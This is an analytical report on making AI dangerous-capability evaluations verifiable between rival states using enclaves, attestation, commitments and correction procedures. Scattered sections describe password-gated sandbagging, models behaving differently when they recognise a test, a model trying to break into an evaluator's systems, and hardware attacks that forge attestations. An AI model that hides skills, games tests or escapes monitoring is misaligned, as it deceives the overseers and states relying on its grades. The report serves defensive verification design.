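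An outsider who can't rebuild the software must get a list of approved measurements from someone else. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) recommends that an independent body keep this list, because an agency that keeps the list for its own system has a conflict of interest.

If all six checks succeed and the hardware worked as its maker promises, C knows that A's committed file passed between 100 and 199 of the 400 questions in B's committed file, according to B's marking rules.

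### Whether A uses the model it submitted

The commitment identifies the file that A sent to the enclave, not the model that A's customers or intelligence services use. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to close this gap for customers. Their protocol has three steps, each in a fresh enclave:

1. The developer may first have an enclave compress its model so that it fits on a smaller machine. The enclave attests to the hashes of both versions, which shows that one came from the other.
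2. The developer and the auditor upload their files to a second enclave, which runs the audit and logs the attested result.
3. The developer loads the model into a third enclave, which serves users. This enclave fetches the earlier attestations and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the audit result, the user's prompt and the answer. A user who gets a harmful answer can take this record to a regulator.

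The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Schnabl and colleagues compared the compressed model running in the enclave with the same model on ordinary processors and with an uncompressed version on a GPU. The three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, tested summarising, general knowledge (MMLU) and responses to toxic messages.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU score |
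|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the four-core processor without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. It was also 110 times slower.

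This is affordable for a small model. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens for each of B's 400 questions, a round would take about 60 hours and cost $23. Memory is a more serious limit, because a leading model would not fit. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. The later trial of GLM-5.1 suggests that the overhead can fall much further.

The compressed model scored 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent in three runs, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to randomness in how it picks words. With A and B's cutoff at 50 per cent, the same file would have received different grades depending on the run. The uncompressed model scored at least six points higher, so proof that a compressed model came from an uncompressed one does not show that both would earn the same grade.

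Schnabl and colleagues state other limits besides the need to trust the hardware vendor. Users might still be able to copy parts of the model by sending it many prompts, and the published protocols leave out details that a real system would need, such as protection against replayed messages.

A could use the third step for its public service. Customers in C could then check that the tested model was answering them, but A would need a new grade after every update, because any change to the weights changes the hash. The method does little about C's main worry, which is that A's intelligence services might use a stronger model to break into C's networks, because they would run that model on machines that never send C an attestation.

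### What the questions measure

C has only B's word that the 400 questions test skill at breaking into networks, and a valid attestation doesn't show that they do. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, one safety filter caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and the proof that the filter had run was just as valid when it missed something. Similarly, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if treaty inspectors can verify that a model scores below some limit, somebody has to show separately that the limit addresses the danger.

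Models can also pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, looks for cheating in its evaluations and treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum. AISI describes a hacking test that a set-up error made impossible to solve, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. A's model has no network connection in its sandbox, but it could still exploit a careless marking rule, such as one that passes any answer containing certain keywords.

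B could answer some of these doubts by retiring its questions and then publishing them with the random string from its commitment. C could then confirm that these were the real questions, judge their quality and try them on public models. But B could never use the published questions again, and it would have to show the dangerous ones to a few named inspectors instead of publishing them. C would also get its answer up to a year late.

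C can't tell whether the questions leaked before the run, because the enclave does nothing to stop a spy or a careless employee at B. Because A wants a low grade, it could use leaked questions to train its model to fail exactly those 400. One way to detect this is for A to submit the same model, under the same commitment, in both the last round on the old questions and the first round on new ones. A jump from `25-49` to `50-74` would suggest a leak, although a model near the cutoff could also change grade by chance.

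### Whether the model tried its best

High grades are hard to fake without knowing the questions, because the model has to pass at least 300 of them. But A could easily fake a low grade by training its model to show its full skill only when a prompt contains a password. B's questions would not contain the password, and every signature and hash would still be correct.

How much C learns from a low grade therefore depends on how likely A is to cheat. Suppose C thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A's model is dangerous, and a 50 per cent chance that A would disguise a dangerous model. Ignoring chance errors, the probability that a model with a low grade is dangerous is

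(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) ≈ 0.18.

If C believes that A would always disguise a dangerous model, the probability stays at 30 per cent and the grade tells C nothing.

The model might also underperform without A's help. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found in December 2025 that models could sometimes hold back when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously.

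AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make models possible to monitor have since been weakening.

Models also recognise tests more often, although a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of the test to a particular choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

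*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when a line in the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the results very tentative.

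These findings concern honesty more than skill, so they don't show that models hide abilities in exams. But C should assume that A's model recognises B's test, since a run of 400 exam questions is distinctive. The enclave could check for hidden skill by training a copy of the model on a few similar questions and then testing it. A model that is hiding a skill may recover it faster than a model without the skill could learn it. A would have to agree to the training, and the two sides would have to decide whether the grade applied to the original or the copy.

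### Collusion and attacks on attestation

If A and B both gain from C's restraint, their signatures on a low grade are weak evidence that the grade is real. The enclave's signature is meant to prevent them from inventing a grade, but they control the building that houses the enclave and may be able to tamper with it.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises attacks, published in 2025, by researchers with physical access to a server and equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD enclave. If A and B used such attacks together, they could publish any grade they liked and all six of C's checks would succeed.

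The makers do not dispute that such attacks work, but they say their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, and Intel told the researchers that an update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. Both companies had responded the same way earlier that year to an attack on an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, Intel urged its customers to protect their machines physically.

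Other attacks threaten secrecy without physical access. In April 2026, researchers reported that a malicious cloud operator could infer sensitive data from Intel enclaves by observing how programs used shared parts of the processor. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), is that programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines. A's and B's own software would then be responsible for more of the protection.

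ANSSI advises users who consider the operator potentially hostile to choose one they trust, or use their own machines in a place they control, rather than rely on enclaves. The agency still recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence because they make many attacks harder. But it notes that researchers have regularly got around the enclaves' protections for ten years, and that none of the platforms has gone through Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

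Akkus and Rimac's certificates resemble A and B's result statement and depend on the same conditions. Akkus and Rimac assume that the enclave's protections hold and that the data owner does not collude with the operator. C needs its own reasons to believe both assumptions.

The most practical remedy is to know where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects now accept only processors in secure locations, and that the strictest approach is to list individual processors. A key stolen from any other machine is then useless. A and B add this rule:

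19. **Registered machines.** The enclave runs only on processors whose identifiers appear in this policy. Both parties seal and guard the machines together. Any state that relies on the results may inspect the seals and keep an observer there during a round.

Guards from both sides can stop A or B from tampering alone. C needs its own observer to rule out tampering by both.

### Chips from more than one country

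Guards do not protect against the company that made the chip. Its keys certify every attestation, so a government that could compel the company to certify a false key could forge results without touching A and B's machine. ANSSI says that enclaves do not address threats from manufacturers, their suppliers or anyone powerful enough to coerce them. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a rival of the United States has good reason not to rely on their certification alone.

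A and B could run each round on two types of hardware and release a grade only if both produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running audits on several types of hardware so that people can choose which attestation to trust. They point out that this makes results harder to forge but also makes secrets easier to steal, because each machine holds copies of the secret files.

Suppose each type of processor has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The attacker then has a 0.25 per cent chance of forging a grade, which requires breaking both types, and a 9.75 per cent chance of stealing the files, which requires breaking only one. The weaknesses are probably not fully independent, because the attacks by Chuang and colleagues worked on both Intel and AMD processors.

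To satisfy rival states, the second type of hardware would have to come from a country that the first maker's government doesn't control. Either A would then have to put its weights on a chip that B's government might have tampered with, or B would have to put its questions on a chip that A's government might have tampered with. A and B would bear this risk to give C extra assurance. They would also need a second build of the software and a way to stop small rounding differences from changing grades. A and B therefore keep one type of hardware, and C still has to trust its maker.

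### Runs outside the system

C can see every round that A and B logged, but not what A does elsewhere. Baker and colleagues divide verifying AI agreements into two tasks, checking the computing that states declare and making sure there is no undeclared computing. A signed grade helps only with checking declared computing.

For the second, they propose several independent kinds of evidence: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect states to be able to get around the technical measures until research advances considerably. Measures that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

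Even the full set might miss what A is most likely to hide. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their approach could reveal the training of a secret model. But trying 50 variants of an existing model on a few hundred questions takes far less computing power.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let C check a grade without trusting any chip. It is a piece of data anyone can use to verify that a particular program, run on committed files, produced a particular result, and it reveals nothing else about the files. Its security comes from mathematics, so a stolen hardware key wouldn't help a forger.

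Bicakci compared the options for an AI system that helps a public agency assess grant applications. Zero-knowledge proofs give a stronger guarantee than enclave attestation, but generating one for a language model with tens of billions of parameters still takes far too much computing. Bicakci therefore recommends enclaves for now and sees the proofs as an alternative for the medium to long term.

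A further difficulty is that whoever generates the proof needs both secret files, so either A would see B's questions or B would get A's weights. Secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data, could solve this in principle, but Bicakci considers it impractical for large models too.

The enclave could generate the proof instead. Someone who broke into it could then steal both files but not forge a grade for them. The proof would have to fix the random numbers the model uses to pick its words, or a cheat could rerun the test until a favourable grade came up. A and B would also have to avoid proof systems based on pairings, which often produce the shortest proofs, because they have already ruled out pairings for their signatures.

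Even a perfect proof that was easy to produce would establish only how the committed model did on the committed questions. C would still have doubts about the deployed model, the quality of the questions and the model's effort.

### Who should be able to check

Akkus and Rimac say attestation usually involves two parties, an enclave and someone communicating with it. A and B's enclave signs its results so that anyone can check them, but designers can instead make a result convincing only to named recipients.

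The enclave can let each recipient verify a result without being able to prove it to others. The simplest way is to share a different secret key with each recipient and use that key to compute a checksum of the result. Nobody else can be sure that the enclave computed the checksum, because the recipient could have computed it with the same key. The test-ban treaty's stations use signatures to avoid this ambiguity, but it can be useful when a result is sensitive. If an official leaks the grade, journalists can report it but can't use the checksum to prove that it came from the enclave.

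A might want this protection because thieves and hostile states could learn from a high grade which model is worth stealing. Parties might also agree to share more detail, such as scores by category, if nobody could prove the figures in public. But C would have to become a named recipient or take A's and B's word, and A and B could tell different audiences different things.

The restriction is also easy to defeat. A recipient could keep its secret key in its own enclave, which would run a public program that can check results but not create them. The enclave's attestation would convince any outsider who trusted the hardware.

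A compromise is to log proof that a valid result exists and encrypt the grade so that only the recipients can read it. Outsiders could then confirm that testing continued without learning the grade. This would not work well for A and B, because each grade has consequences that people can see. If A suddenly restricts who can use its model, outsiders can guess that it scored at least 50 per cent. A and B therefore let anyone check their results.

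### Claims, evidence and remaining trust

| Claim | Evidence available to C | Whom or what C must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agreed in advance to accept the outcome | Their signatures | The governments' word that the keys are theirs |
| An enclave produced the grade `25-49` | The enclave's signature and attestation | The hardware maker and those guarding the machine |
| The published program calculated the grade | C's own rebuild | The compiler and the closed firmware |
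| A and B fixed their files before the run | Commitments in the logged run approval | The enclave, to have checked the files |
| C sees the same record as everyone else | Both logs, with witness signatures | At least five of the seven witnesses |
| The grade is still current | The expiry date and the latest log entries | A's and B's judgement that 90 days is safe |
| A uses the model it submitted | None, except for a public service that runs in an enclave | A |
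| The questions measure hacking skill | The retired questions, if B publishes them | B, until then |
| The questions had not leaked | A steady grade when B changes its file | B's security |
| The model tried its best | None, unless the enclave also trains and tests a copy | A and its model |
| A and B did not invent the grade | Their opposing interests and C's observer at the machine | The observer and the hardware maker |
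| A has no other runs or stronger models | Intelligence and whistleblowers | A, for whatever these miss |

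## Emergencies, corrections and changes to the policy

A and B wrote their rules for normal operation, but they want the agreement to last for years. In that time, a run may reveal a danger that a grade can't convey, a published grade may turn out to be wrong, and one side will want to change the policy. The side asking for an exception may have a good reason or may be trying to get around a rule, and the other side can't look inside the enclave to find out which.

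### Fukushima and the tsunami warnings

The test-ban organisation, which gives its data to member states but not to the public, faced such an emergency in 2011. On 11 March an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. According to the CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response*, a monitoring station about 200 kilometres away began picking up radioactive particles the next day.

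Butler, in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*, reported that the organisation sent its members detailed measurements every day but had no mandate to publish them. Its members had let it release radiation data about nuclear tests, but had never agreed to let it do so for accidents. The CTBTO started sharing its data with the IAEA and the World Health Organization after they asked for it on 17 March, six days after the earthquake. (A senior IAEA official, quoted by the CTBTO a year later, said that his agency had the data within the first hour, which is hard to reconcile with that date.)

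The public got the data because individual governments decided to release it. Austria's weather service put it online after what an official called "a very short discussion", and Germany and the Philippines followed, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013). Its author had worked in the organisation's press office at the time of the releases. A Swedish research director told Butler that the confidentiality of the data was a "grey zone".

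The member states already had an exception for a different kind of emergency. In December 2004, 78 of the network's stations recorded the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami. India, one of the worst-hit countries, could not receive the data because it had not signed the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* reports that years of talks about wider sharing had achieved almost nothing before the disaster. Some states worried about confidentiality, and others thought the organisation would drift from its main task.

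Ten weeks after the tsunami, the states agreed to a trial in which they would share only seismic and underwater sound data, and only with warning organisations that UNESCO recognised and that asked for it (CTBTO, 2005). They made the arrangement permanent in November 2006, as the news site Scoop reported, and Japan signed the first formal agreement in August 2008, according to CTBTO's *New tsunami arrangements*. CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* now lists 23 warning centres in 22 countries, which gain up to three minutes from the data. Each country still issues its own public warnings.

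The tsunami exception worked because it specified the data, the recipients and the purpose, but its narrow terms also meant that it didn't help with radiation in 2011. The CTBTO joined the standing committee for nuclear emergencies in 2012, and describes a later arrangement with the IAEA that includes "confirmation of no detection". With these routine messages, recipients don't have to guess whether silence means that nothing has happened or that an instrument is broken.

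Austria could publish the measurements because it already had them. A and B can't rely on a government to do the same, because neither of them sees what happens during a run and the enclave erases everything afterwards. Anything they may need in an emergency therefore has to be in the release code beforehand.

### Ways to release more than a grade

One option is to add `alarm` to the permitted outcomes. B marks ten of its 400 questions as tripwires, each requiring a complete attack on a simulated power grid. If the model passes at least eight, the enclave releases `alarm` instead of a grade. Cankaya proposes something similar for data centres, where the verifier's sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals and send only an alarm.

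B could abuse this by choosing tripwires that test some other ability it is curious about. A can demand that B show the tripwires to agreed inspectors once the file is retired, which would expose the abuse, but only after it had happened. Even when the alarm doesn't go off, A learns that B has questions about power grids, and B learns from every ordinary grade that the model failed at least three of the ten tripwires.

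An alarm sent with the grade on the seventh day may come too late, but the enclave can't send it immediately because the timing would leak information. If the alarm could come at noon on any of seven days, a round would have 12 possible outcomes and could leak 3.58 bits. A single fixed alarm hour keeps a round to six possible outcomes, or 2.59 bits. At that hour the enclave always sends either `clear` or `alarm`, padded to the same length.

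Most alarms may be false. Suppose that one round in 100 involves a real emergency, that the tripwires catch 95 per cent of these, and that 2 per cent of all other rounds set off the alarm by mistake. The probability that an alarm is real is then

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32.

The alarm should therefore trigger reversible precautions, such as taking the model offline. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the parties treat every technical fault as cheating, but will deter nobody if cheaters can always blame a malfunction.

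The enclave could tell a neutral third key-holder more than one word by writing a detailed report, with the exact score and the model's answers, and encrypting it so that only the key-holder could read it. But one side might bribe, threaten or hack the key-holder, and a single stolen key would open every report on file. If the enclave wrote reports only in emergencies, the existence of an encrypted report would reveal that there was an emergency. To avoid this, the enclave would have to write one in every round, and A and B would then have a growing archive of exactly the data that rule 11 erases.

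Charnock and colleagues suggest that an AI company's evaluator could send a government body a largely unredacted report on a particularly serious or unresolved finding. The threshold for sending it, the recipient and the remaining redactions would be agreed in advance. This suits a company and an evaluator under the same government, but rival states have no government above them to receive the report.

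The enclave could also hold the detailed report for 72 hours and then publish it unless both parties objected. Either party could force publication by not objecting, so B could obtain A's exact score every month. If A and B both wanted to hide a danger from a third state, they could both object, though outsiders would know this when no report appeared. If one objection were enough to stop publication, either party could veto it. A party whose network has failed also can't object, so silence may not mean consent.

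Finally, each side could have the right to disclose what it knows on its own. B could warn power companies about the weaknesses that its tripwires exploit, and A could describe how its model behaves in A's own tests. Either side could abuse this right for propaganda. For example, B could announce that A's model is dangerous with no proof beyond the published outcome. Having the right reveals nothing about a run, because it exists every month, but people will draw conclusions when a party uses it.

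A and B adopt this right immediately, since it releases nothing from the enclave. They also want the alarm but can't yet agree on the tripwires, so they leave it for a later version of the policy.

### Laws that require a report

If A is a company, it may have to report some dangers whatever its agreement with B says. The deadlines depend on where it operates:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, Code of Practice |
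|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | The same | Updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

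The American deadlines come from the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European deadlines come from a voluntary code, but the EU's AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the European deadlines, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the two-day limit.

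A high grade or an alarm would not by itself count as an incident under New York or California law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, in nearly the same words as California's law. Three require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that demonstrates greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. New York's law covers only nongovernmental developers, so it would not apply if A were a state.

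A private contract can't cancel these duties. California also forbids developers to sign contracts that stop their safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so an American agency in B's position could insist on secrecy that a foreign government could not.

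The damage to secrecy is smaller than it sounds. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, although officials may pass the reports to other parts of government. More importantly, A can report only what it has, and it has never had B's questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to handle compelled disclosure, including notice to the other party where the law permits it. A and B add:

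20. **Disclosure outside a result.** Either party may disclose its own secrets and anything already in the public logs. This policy does not restrict reports that the law requires or protects. A party that makes a required report tells the other on the same day, unless the law forbids it.

### Correcting a grade

Suppose that in June 2027 an engineer finds that the marking program fails every answer longer than 4,000 characters, regardless of quality. A's grade from May, `25-49`, could therefore be too low. Nobody can remove the grade from the logs, and its signatures remain valid.

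A faulty grade expires after 90 days if a newer grade doesn't replace it first, but readers cannot tell from either event that the grade was wrong. The parties therefore need to issue a correction, which is a signed statement containing the hash of the faulty result and a new outcome. If the new outcome is `no result`, the correction revokes the old grade without replacing it. Anyone who relies on a grade has to check the logs for later corrections, because a correction does not change the old statement.

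A and B base the decision to revoke a grade on evidence that anyone can check. The party that reports a fault must reproduce it with a public model and public questions. The other party must then approve the repaired program, or the logs will record an unjustified refusal. A and B use this rule because a party that could revoke a grade alone would have a veto after publication, while requiring both to agree would let the party that benefited from the error block the correction.

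The enclave has erased the model's answers, so it has to run the test again on the same committed files. To keep chance from changing the grade, the enclave derives all its random choices from the random value in the original result statement. If the hardware and the order of the arithmetic are also the same, the model gives the same answers and only the marking changes.

This appeal can still leak information, because one party proposes the repair after seeing the grade. If A's "repair" affected only answers about email servers and the grade changed, A would learn something about B's questions on that subject. The public demonstration limits this leakage, since a repair must fix only the demonstrated fault. An appeal also releases only one of the usual five outcomes and replaces the next monthly round, so the year's total stays within the leakage budget. After round 12, A can instead submit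 the same model in the first round on B's new file.

In the prototype that runs a language model as an auditor, a wrongly flagged party can appeal by making a small correction to its data or proposing a second question whose answer clears it. A dishonest party could keep trying small changes until one worked, so the prototype's public record also includes failed appeals. A and B allow one appeal per round and log every attempt.

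Faults in B's questions need stricter treatment. Rule 2 bars B from changing single questions, and A and B apply it to corrections too, because a changed grade could reveal whether the model passed the corrected question. Three faulty questions can change the grade only if the score is within three passes of a cut, which is true of six of the 100 scores in a middle grade. B logs how many questions are faulty and fixes them in its next file.

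A stolen signing key requires faster action, so its owner must be able to revoke it without anyone else's agreement. Otherwise the thief could keep signing while the parties negotiated. But A might falsely claim a theft to disown a bad grade, so a revocation applies only to documents logged after it.

21. **Corrections.** A party may appeal once against a result, after it has reproduced the fault on public files. The appeal uses the original files and random value, replaces the next round and counts towards both leakage budgets. Existing restrictions continue until it ends.

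22. **Lost keys.** Either party may revoke its own key at any time. Results and run approvals already in a log remain valid.

### Changing the policy and the code

After any change to the policy or the measured software, approvals for the old version no longer match, so nobody can use an old signature to authorize a changed version. But even a small improvement requires a new build, a new review and new signatures. If the release code changes, the parties also need a new proof.

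Both parties also signed the old versions, so after an update an operator might still try to start one that has a known flaw. The enclave's policy number alone won't prevent this, because old software can't detect that a newer version exists. Each party must therefore check the enclave's measurement before uploading a file, and outsiders must reject results from any version that the logs list as retired.

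Some enclaves keep data between runs by encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from the measurement. Only the same software on the same chip can decrypt this "sealed" data, so even a one-line patch leaves the new version unable to read it. Developers can tie the key to the software's publisher instead, but the publisher could then write a new program that reads all the sealed data. Developers can also give the old software a function that transfers the data to the new version, but this adds another way for data to leave the enclave, which the parties have to prove safe.

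A and B avoid the problem because their enclave erases both files after each round, and each party uploads its file again only after checking the new software. This also protects them against retroactive widening, in which a new policy releases more about files submitted under an old one. If a future version released exact scores, A could withhold its earlier models.

Arms-control treaties make technical changes easier than substantive ones. Under Article VII of the test-ban treaty, an ordinary amendment passes only if no state votes against it at the amendment conference, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A technical or administrative change to the monitoring system is approved if the Executive Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. It takes effect 180 days after the states receive notice of its approval. If any state objects, the change goes to the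 full conference. States have never used this simpler procedure, because the treaty is not yet in force.

New START set up a joint commission through which the United States and Russia could agree on changes to the treaty's protocol without a new ratification, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. This process worked only if both countries were willing to take part. In November 2022 Russia postponed a session of the commission at short notice, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty.

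A and B must both sign every change. Treating silence as consent would be risky for software, because a harmful line can hide in a patch that looks technical. A security patch can take effect as soon as both have signed it, provided that it does not alter the policy, the marking program or the release code. Other changes wait 60 days so that outsiders can read them.

One side may refuse to sign an urgent patch. Suppose researchers find a flaw that lets an operator read the enclave's memory, and B suspects that A's patch contains a back door. Letting A install the patch alone might let in a back door, but if they continued without the patch, the operator might steal both files. Stopping is the only safe choice, and either party can stop alone. The enclave holds secrets for only seven days a month, so if they pause between rounds, it contains nothing to steal.

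A pause also stops testing of A's models. Rule 15 already deals with most of this problem by tightening the restrictions when a grade expires, unless B is to blame for the delay. The party that rejects a patch must identify the lines it objects to, and outsiders can judge the objection because the source code is public.

23. **Versions and patches.** Every change needs both signatures and a new entry in both logs. It takes effect after 60 days, or immediately for a security patch that leaves the policy, the marking program and the release code unchanged. It never applies to files already submitted. Either party may suspend testing over a published security flaw. If a round is under way, it ends in `no result`.

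### An amendment, day by day

In the autumn of 2027, A and B agree on the tripwires and add the alarm as a sixth outcome. With six outcomes, 12 rounds can reveal up to 31.08 bits, so they also raise the limit for new question files from 28 bits to 32.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | B logs its proposal for version 2 |
| 15 September | The engineers publish the new release code and log its hash |
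| 1 October | Each side has rebuilt the software and checked the new proof |
| 15 October | In rehearsals with a public model, easy tripwires produce `alarm` and hard ones produce `clear` |
| 1 November | Both parties sign version 2 and log it, which starts the 60 days |
| 3 December | B gives 30 days' notice of a new question file |
| 6 December | The last round under version 1 starts |
| 31 December | Version 2 takes effect and the logs list version 1 as retired |
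| 3 January 2028 | Both parties check the new measurement, upload their files and start the first round |

The change leaves fewer rounds for A's model family, whose limit stays at 84 bits. After 12 rounds under version 1, the remaining budget would have covered 24 more. At the new rate of 2.59 bits per round, it covers 21.

### An emergency, day by day

On Monday 6 March 2028, A submits a new model. The parties have signed a statement for each possible message, including `clear` and `alarm`. The enclave runs the ten tripwire questions first.

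At noon on Wednesday the enclave releases `alarm`, erases both files and shuts down. Nobody knows yet whether the alarm is real. The restrictions for the top grade apply at once, so A withdraws the model from its customers that afternoon. In the evening B gives power companies a confidential description of the weaknesses behind its tripwires. B doesn't need A's consent for this, because the questions are its own.

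On Thursday, A's staff run the model on a public simulation of a power grid, where they can read every answer, and see it plan a complete attack. They then search their customer records and find someone using the model to probe a real electricity company. Because nobody has been hurt, neither American law would require a report, even if it applied to A. A still warns the electricity company and the national cybersecurity agency within hours, as rule 20 allows.

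On Friday A announces that the alarm was real. B can't verify this, but A has little reason to make a false claim that keeps its own product off the market. The enclave would normally release a grade the following Monday, but it releases nothing because the alarm ended the round.

A submits a retrained model on 3 April. The enclave releases `clear` on 5 April and `50-74` on 10 April, and A may then offer the new model to a restricted group of users. B still has to consider whether A removed the dangerous ability or taught the model to hide it.

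If A's staff had found nothing on Thursday, A could have appealed in the April round, but the model would have stayed offline for about a month. At the assumed error rate, A should expect one such false alarm roughly every four years.
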